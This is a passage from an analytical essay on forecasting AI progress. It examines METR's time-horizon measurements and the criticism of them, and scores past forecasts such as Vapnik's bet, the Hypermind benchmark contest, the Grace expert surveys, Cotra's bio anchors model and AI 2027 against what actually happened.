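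The researchers also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. That evidence is now old. Messy tasks may also be longer, so messiness alone may not explain the low success rate. Success rates could also be low but rising quickly. METR's November update included more open-ended tasks, which partly addresses Witkin's objection.

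His criticism of the human completion times is harder to dismiss. METR found the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and most of these people had little prior knowledge of the task. METR used about three successful attempts for each task in its main collection. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

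A horizon of five hours for the hired people could thus be between about 17 minutes and an hour for the maintainers. The right figure depends on whom the AI system would replace. A company that normally gives a job to an outside contractor could reasonably use METR's times, but they are much too long for an engineer who has worked on the same program for years.

Witkin also objects that METR's hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly. The incentive is less clear than he suggests, because the fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average completion time. On a four-hour task at $75 an hour, that bonus was $300. An extra hour earned $75, so it raised a person's expected pay only if it reduced their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. With three people per task, that chance was only about 33% on average.

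METR argued in the original study that the trend would matter even if all its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the study's main authors adds that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. Witkin replies that experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the curve shallower.

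Suppose experts are no faster than METR's participants on the shortest tasks and five times faster on the longest, with their advantage growing steadily in between. The logarithm of the horizon then grows 17% more slowly, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.5 months. If experts are 18 times faster on the longest tasks, the doubling time becomes about ten months. Correcting for expert speed could therefore make a forecast date noticeably later, but the horizon would still grow exponentially.

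The level of the horizon matters more when forecasting a date. With a doubling time of seven months, a fivefold error in the horizon moves the date at which systems reach a given task length by 16 months, and an 18-fold error moves it by 29 months. METR's defence of its trend therefore doesn't apply to predictions that AI will do a particular job by a particular year.

Training on the test tasks, or on similar ones, is a greater threat to the trend itself. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in METR's main collection. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public answers. Keeping tasks private wouldn't solve the problem because, as the January note points out, developers train their models extensively on similar exercises that a program can score. Horizons on such tasks could then keep doubling while ability on work that is hard to score grows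 more slowly.

METR found a gap between software and visual computer use that amounts to about three to four years if both horizons double every seven months. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Because of these gaps, a horizon measured on software can't be used to predict when other work will be automated, though the gaps don't show that progress elsewhere is slow.

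### From success rates to time saved

Even within software, a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can hand over all tasks of up to an hour. Someone has to write the instructions and check the result, and do the work again if the system has failed. If instructions and checking take c minutes, the system succeeds with probability p, and the person would need 60 minutes alone, the average time with the system is

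c + (1 − p) × 60 minutes.

This assumes that the person always notices a failure and then starts from scratch. For a system with the slope of 0.6 used earlier for METR's curve, longer horizons have the following effect on a one-hour task:

| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Average time, 15 minutes of checking | Average time, 30 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
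| 2 hours | 60% | 39 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 4 hours | 70% | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 8 hours | 78% | 28 minutes | 43 minutes |

With 30 minutes of checking, the system in the top row saves no time. With 15 minutes, an eightfold increase in the horizon reduces the average time by only 37%. The real saving could be even smaller if, as the note predicts, better systems fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. It could be larger if they need less checking or leave useful work behind when they fail.

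When a mistake is expensive or hard to notice, a task may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at 99% success, because that would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a system that did everything correctly would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. A benchmark with as large a share of faulty problems as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified couldn't come close to testing this kind of reliability.

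Projects of several months raise a different problem because most require people to work together. The tasks METR had used at the time were self-contained, and none involved repeated exchanges with a person, so it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback an employee gets from a manager.

Prices don't easily solve these problems. SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs, gives each task a dollar value. OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate, even though better-paid jobs should take longer and so be harder for AI. The METR author does not know why there is no correlation. He would instead estimate how much AI speeds up research by recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, using logs from their coding tools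 or screen recordings.

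## Extrapolations compared with what happened

Many forecasts about machine learning are now old enough to check. Some forecasters extended a curve of test scores, some predicted that a particular method would succeed, and some projected the computing power that AI would need. When a forecast was wrong, we can usually tell which of the five steps from chart to forecast failed. The first step seldom failed, since scores nearly always rose.

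### Predicting which methods would last

In March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs made two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as the witness. Jackel headed the group that had built the digit networks, and Vapnik was one of the inventors of the support-vector machine. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks do well on large datasets, with clear conditions and mathematical bounds. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

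Both predictions failed, since nobody had the theory by 2000 and people were still using such networks in 2005. Yet Vapnik's bet had looked good for years. In 2002 a support-vector machine led the list kept by MNIST's creators, and extrapolating from the two methods' results would have supported him. But its lead depended partly on varied training examples, which neural networks could also use, and a convolutional network overtook it the next year. Vapnik was closer to right about neural networks' popularity, because many researchers had given up on them by then.

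In speech recognition, the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations (roughly the share of words a system gets wrong) fell during the 1990s and then improved little for most of the 2000s, so forecasters had a flat trend to extrapolate. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas: The Unrecognized Death of Speech Recognition* that accuracy had stopped rising in 2001, well short of human level.

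The next year, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft reported that a deep neural network had cut the error rate on one test of telephone speech from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 a Microsoft system had an error rate of about 6% on another such test, roughly the same as professional transcribers. The two tests used different recordings, so their scores can't be plotted on one curve, but the earlier drop of about a third was measured on a single test. Fortner was right that progress had stalled, but he mistook the limit of one family of methods for the limit of the task.

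The ImageNet contest had a similar break from its earlier trend in 2012, but without a long plateau first. The contest counted an error when the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Another fall by the same proportion would have given 23.6% in 2012, but AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, got 15.3%. At the earlier pace, the error rate would have taken about six years from 2011 to fall that far.

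The runner-up in 2012 used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Extrapolating the trend therefore overestimated how much the old methods would improve and greatly underestimated progress at the frontier. I would not put much weight on a line through two points, and no well-known forecaster drew this one, but a longer record of the old methods would not have helped predict AlexNet's result either.

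### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the frontier score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The results for the first year were:

| Benchmark | Test items | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
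| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Short videos of actions | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters gave probabilities for the whole range of scores, and the first two outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals. They had not expected scores on MATH to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found that forecast surprisingly bold, and Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, also doubted that progress would be so fast.

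The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that Steinhardt paid separately for a forecast about 2026. Samotsvety put a score of 50.3%, which was reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

The size of the miss on MATH was also partly luck. Google's Minerva set the new record on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed one day earlier. MMLU is better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, because Chinchilla had reached 67.5% three months before the deadline.

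The MATH paper stated that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that large gains would need better algorithms as well as scale. That may well have been correct. Minerva was trained on a large collection of mathematical text, and its score came from a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. A forecaster could have the right curve for model size and still miss the score by 38 points, because the training text and the voting also raised it.

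### The second year of the contest

By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these results with several sets of forecasts, including his own, published in July 2022. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well.

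Hypermind's participants missed again on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining Minerva with Chinchilla would already give 74.2%. He had made his own forecast by examining overall trends, then listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each might add. He forgot, for example, that larger models would also be trained on more data, which made his forecast lower, and that a new record-holder might be trained on less mathematics than Minerva, which made it higher.

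Steinhardt also ranked the participants of a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The AI experts ranked higher. But the forecasts were for scores in 2024, which had not yet happened, so he judged them against Metaculus's newer forecasts instead of outcomes. At the start of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55%.

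The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored all 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The 169 participants had also forecast other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the experts could still have been more accurate on AI, though Steinhardt's two benchmarks are weak evidence that they were.

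### Two surveys of AI researchers

Surveys cover far more questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) checked two surveys in which the researcher Katja Grace asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones. The forecasts of the 352 experts surveyed in 2016 looked accurate. By Alexander's grading, six milestones came earlier than the experts' median date, six came later, and only one fell outside their 90% interval. The experts had predicted that a machine would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

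The 2022 survey put the same questions to mostly different experts, and their predictions were much less accurate. Nine milestones had come earlier than the experts predicted, eight of them outside the 90% interval, and none had come late. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five milestones that the experts had predicted were four to ten years away.

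The count of nine to zero overstates the bias, however. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. Three of the nine had also happened before the survey went out, including a poker program's victory over champions in 2019, which the experts predicted for 2027. That is a bad mistake, but it is about what AI could already do rather than how fast it would improve.

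Without those three, at least five of the remaining 29 milestones were reached before the date by which experts gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect at most about three to ever be reached that early. ChatGPT accounts for nearly all of the excess, so it is closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

Alexander found a less flattering explanation for the accuracy of the 2016 survey's forecasts. The median milestone moved three years further away in the six years between the two surveys. The experts seemed partly to place milestones the same comfortable number of years away whenever they were asked, and the events of 2016 to 2022 happened to fit. Small changes in wording also made a large difference in 2016. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question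 asked about every occupation.

More recent surveys have given earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a similar milestone moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. An estimate that changes that much in a year was probably not very well founded.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Roser used in his article, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. Her median prediction for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours and she had added a few hours in case growth had sped up.

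Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had meanwhile joined METR, did not trust the exact number. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and ten months of the year remained, so her new guess was more than 100 hours.

Her first forecast had extended one of several possible lines. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, METR's doubling times on its original tasks give the following horizons for the end of 2026:

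| Trend since | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

The most recent trend was already well above Cotra's 80th percentile when she made the forecast. All three lines fit their own part of the data, so the error was in choosing which one to extrapolate. Her new guess of 100 hours requires a doubling about every 90 days.

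Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in May had already passed Cotra's 20th percentile. METR has so few tasks of that length that it may be unable to tell whether the final figure is nearer 24 hours or 100. Cotra also doubts that the horizon will keep its meaning as a measure of skill. People cannot usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a team can divide a month of programming into smaller jobs. If AI systems can do the same, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage much longer ones, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in skill.

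By the middle of 2026, she thought another prediction had failed, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She looked more closely in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and found the case more ambiguous. The experts in Grace's surveys predicted in 2016 that a machine would be able to prove theorems of that standard in 2066, and in 2022 they moved the date to 2037. Alexander judged the experts' record to be balanced in 2023, but it would look less so if he graded it again.

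Cotra had also taken part in an earlier survey, for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. She expected the annualised revenue of leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, but the published outcome was $30.5 billion. The survey's starting figure may explain part of the error. The survey put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, while someone Cotra consulted thought it had been about $6.4 billion. With the higher figure, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, reducing her error from 44% to about 21%.

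### Forecasts that expected too much

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop if it begins to speed up its own research. In the scenario, AI systems outdo the best human programmers by March 2027. The authors later compared the early part of the scenario with actual events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described. A later comparison raised this to about 75%.

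From April 2025 to March 2027 is 23 months. At 65% of the pace, the same progress would take about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. These dates assume a constant ratio, which is doubtful because the scenario's pace increases as AI takes over more research. A modest early shortfall could become a long delay, or could disappear if the speed-up came late. The pace estimates are also self-assessments, though the forecasters had little reason to make their own scenario look too fast.

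In their scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors extrapolated from a cause of progress that had barely begun to have an effect, and they expected it to arrive sooner, or to matter more, than it did. Steinhardt's forecasters, by contrast, did not anticipate additional causes that contributed to progress.

Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions with known outcomes, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters, too, had expected more progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest a month later, forecasters expected far too little progress.

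In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted a curve of error against computation to published image classifiers. Even the more optimistic version of the curve implied that cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation. In a 2021 article, they estimated that this would cost $100 billion.

By 2022 the best systems had an error of about 9%. Nobody has spent $100 billion to get to 5%, so the central projection has not been tested directly, but there are two reasons to think it measured the wrong thing. First, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in that test set are wrong, so a system with an error below 5% would have to reproduce some of those errors. Second, the cost of reaching a given result falls over time. An earlier study had found that the computation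 needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet halved every 16 months, and Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold each year. Together, these rates would make the same result almost a hundred times cheaper after five years.

That correction is probably too generous, because Thompson and colleagues' curve covered systems from different years and so already included some gains from better methods. Their general warning, that improving accuracy on a fixed test takes steeply more computation, agrees with the scaling laws. The warning became a poor guide to later progress in image recognition because researchers changed their methods and moved on to other tests.

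### GPT-3's benchmark curves

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) extrapolated benchmark scores by computation instead of time. OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each so that guessing gave 0 and his estimate of the best possible score gave 1. He plotted the results against each model's loss, then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much computation a lower loss would take.

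He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and predicted that the lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, while the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times GPT-3's computation, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought they were more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 to a million times, and that better chips and methods might bring the cost of getting that far down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

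He first checked his extrapolations in April 2022, using Google's PaLM. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, he added its scores without refitting the S-curves. The average was almost exactly on trend. SuperGLUE was above its curve, common-sense reasoning and reading were on theirs, and factual question answering was below its curve. A year later he added PaLM 2 and the four GPT-4 scores he could find, and the averages were again close to the trend.

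These are good results for such a simple method, but the tests covered a small range of computation. PaLM used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3, estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-4 probably used about 60 times as much as GPT-3. Even the GPT-4 test therefore covers less than two of the three to six factors of ten in the forecast, and only on four benchmarks that were already nearly solved.

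Finnveden found PaLM's score mildly disappointing. It fell on a trend based on the methods of 2020, and he thought two years of better methods should have put it above. In the meantime, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that the scaling laws he relied on described an inefficient way to train, so some errors in the extrapolation seem to have cancelled out.

That revision of the scaling laws can also move two forecasts in opposite directions. It makes training more efficient, which brings powerful AI closer if the threshold is a high enough benchmark score. But it also means that each weight needs more training text, which delays powerful AI if the threshold is a network with as many weights as the brain has connections. Finnveden recalculated a forecast based on the brain threshold and found that the median computation needed rose about 300-fold.

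### Cotra's forecast from computing power

That second forecast was Cotra's, from 2020, which put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. She shortened it in 2022, and the revised version is the source of Roser's 50% chance by 2040. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and then when someone could afford it. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power.

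*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. She expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but assumed that efficiency would improve by 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

Her source was the AlexNet study with the halving time of 16 months, equivalent to an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered that rate because progress on one narrow test with a clear score might be faster than progress on a broad ability. She was open about the weakness of this part, and wrote that she had spent the least time on it. To see how much it matters, suppose that effective computation has to grow by 12 factors of ten:

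| Assumptions | Growth in effective computation per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with the AlexNet study's own rate | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's, with the later estimate of efficiency | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All later estimates | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The efficiency estimate accounts for most of the gap. Lowering the AlexNet trend added four years, and relying on that trend at all added another five. According to Astral Codex Ten, AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier models left far more to find. The estimate was wrong because it used progress on one test as a proxy for progress on frontier models, and the two were not comparable.

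*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this is too lenient on Cotra, arguing that the hard part of the problem is estimating how much computation human-level AI needs and that she got it seriously wrong. No outcome has settled the dispute or refuted her date, because there is no agreement that human-level AI exists yet. But newer forecasts give earlier dates. A later version of her model, with the corrected inputs, gives 2030, though that is also only a forecast.

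The post-mortem shows that her range was too narrow, since she had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model two years after she published it, had blamed the narrow range partly on her treating the rates of progress as single fixed numbers. If she had allowed efficiency to improve by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, the early dates would have seemed much less unlikely.

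### Forecasting the next record

Most of these forecasts concern a handful of tests. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tried one formula on hundreds. They had noticed that records for finishing video games quickly improve by smaller and smaller steps, and they looked for the same pattern in benchmark records up to November 2021. If R is the error rate, their model for the step from record t to the next is

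ln(log-odds of Rₜ − log-odds of Rₜ₊₁) = a + b × ln t + noise.

The estimate of b was about −0.57, so a typical tenth improvement is about a quarter as large as the first (10^−0.57 ≈ 0.27). All benchmarks share b, so even those with only three or four records help to estimate it.

Researchers hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and used a model to predict its size. The average error was 16.93%, against 24.04% for a forecast of no improvement. This comparison flatters the model, because every hidden result was an improvement and a forecast of zero was bound to be wrong. A version of the model in which the steps shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%, and the data could not distinguish between the two.

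The model predicts how big the next record will be but not when it will come. For video games, Erdil and Sevilla combined it with a model of timing and beat a forecast of no change when forecasting eight weeks ahead. They had too little data to do the same for AI.

The extrapolations' estimates of chance variation may be more useful than their central forecast. Suppose Minerva's jump from 6.9% to 50.3% was the first improvement on MATH. That is a step of 2.6 in log-odds, about 12 times the typical first step. Under the fitted model, a jump at least that large has a probability of about 1.6%. With several hundred benchmarks in use, we should expect a few such jumps, although nobody can say on which tests. A forecaster who watches only one benchmark will usually be right to predict a small step.

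### Trend lines and expert judgement

For a few of these questions, we can compare a simple trend with what people predicted. The first two rows of the table below continue the 2021–2022 change in log-odds for one more year.

| Question | Trend line | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 | 85% | 72.5% (Hypermind, July 2022) | 86.4% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 93% | Slightly above the outcome (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
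| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 70% | 30% (Cotra) | 200% |
| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 20 to 62 hours | 24 hours (Cotra) | At least 16 hours by May |

The trend was closer to the outcome on two questions, and Steinhardt was much closer on one. The last question is still open, and its trend depends on the starting year. Knowing the outcomes also makes it easy to choose a line that makes extrapolation look accurate. If the MMLU line is fitted in plain percentages instead of log-odds, it gives 91%, which is still closer than Hypermind's median but no longer nearly exact.

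In a larger test, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* hid the results of the largest models and predicted them from S-curves fitted to smaller ones. Across a tenfold increase in computation, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard tasks, but 18 points for single tasks. The combined score was easier to predict because averaging evens out many of the surprises on single tasks. Ho and colleagues' backtest, whose forecast was only slightly too low after a year, also used a scale that combines many benchmarks.

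None of this compares the curves with human forecasts. An analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo comes somewhat closer. He compared Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Alexander reports that the Metaculus forecasts outscored the rule by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. Their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions, perhaps only because those questions were harder.

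On this evidence, a trend line is better than a quick guess and is especially useful for predicting an average of many tests one year or one factor of ten ahead. We have little evidence that it beats a careful forecaster who knows the trend. Steinhardt avoided predicting 93% on MATH by using trends and then asking what might change them. But judgement can also make a forecast worse. In 2020 Cotra lowered an efficiency trend that was already too slow, and in 2026 she raised the trend for time horizons by far less than she soon thought necessary.

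The choice of cases greatly limits this conclusion. People still talk about Vapnik's bet because neural networks later came to dominate the field, while they forget correct bets against methods that disappeared. Fortner's essay and the logistic fit to METR's data that failed within months are memorable for the same reason.

Timing also biases which forecasting errors we know about. If someone predicts a milestone for 2035 and it happens in 2026, we know in 2026 that the forecast was too slow, but if it doesn't happen until 2044, we learn that the forecast was too fast only after 2035. Even if forecasters erred equally often in both directions, almost all the known errors in long-range forecasts would at first be underestimates of progress. Karpathy's projection to 2055 could also prove too slow early on, but it can't be confirmed for decades.

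Question sets fixed in advance avoid the first problem and are less one-sided than the famous cases. In its first year, Steinhardt's contest had three forecasts that were too low and one that was too high. The 2016 survey was evenly split as of 2023, and the 64 Metaculus questions leaned weakly towards over-optimism. Only the 2022 survey's forecasts were far too slow throughout, and that survey had run for just a year. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. A dozen cases, most of them chosen because they are well known, can't be used to estimate an error rate.

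| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapnik's bet, 1995 | Nobody sensible uses 1995-style neural networks by 2005 | People still used them, and one led on MNIST | Causes persist |
| Fortner on speech, 2010 | Accuracy has stopped rising | Error fell by a third on one test in 2011 | Causes persist |
| ImageNet trend, 2010 to 2011 | 23.6% error in 2012 | 15.3% | Causes persist |
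| Hypermind on MATH, 2021 | 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Causes persist |
| Hypermind on MMLU, 2021 | 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | Causes persist |
| Cotra on time horizons, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May; revised to over 100 | Choice of curve |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI outdoes the best programmers by March 2027 | About 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Causes persist (expected a new one too soon) |
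| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | 5% ImageNet error needs 100,000 times the computation | About 9% by 2022; 5% not reached | Causes persist; score stands for ability |
| Finnveden, 2020 | S-curves for GPT-3's benchmarks | Averages on trend for PaLM and GPT-4 | None so far, over a short range |
| Cotra on computing power, 2020 | Effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold | Comparability of tests |
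| Erdil and Sevilla, 2023 | Size of the next record | 16.93% error, against 24.04% for no change | None, but no dates |
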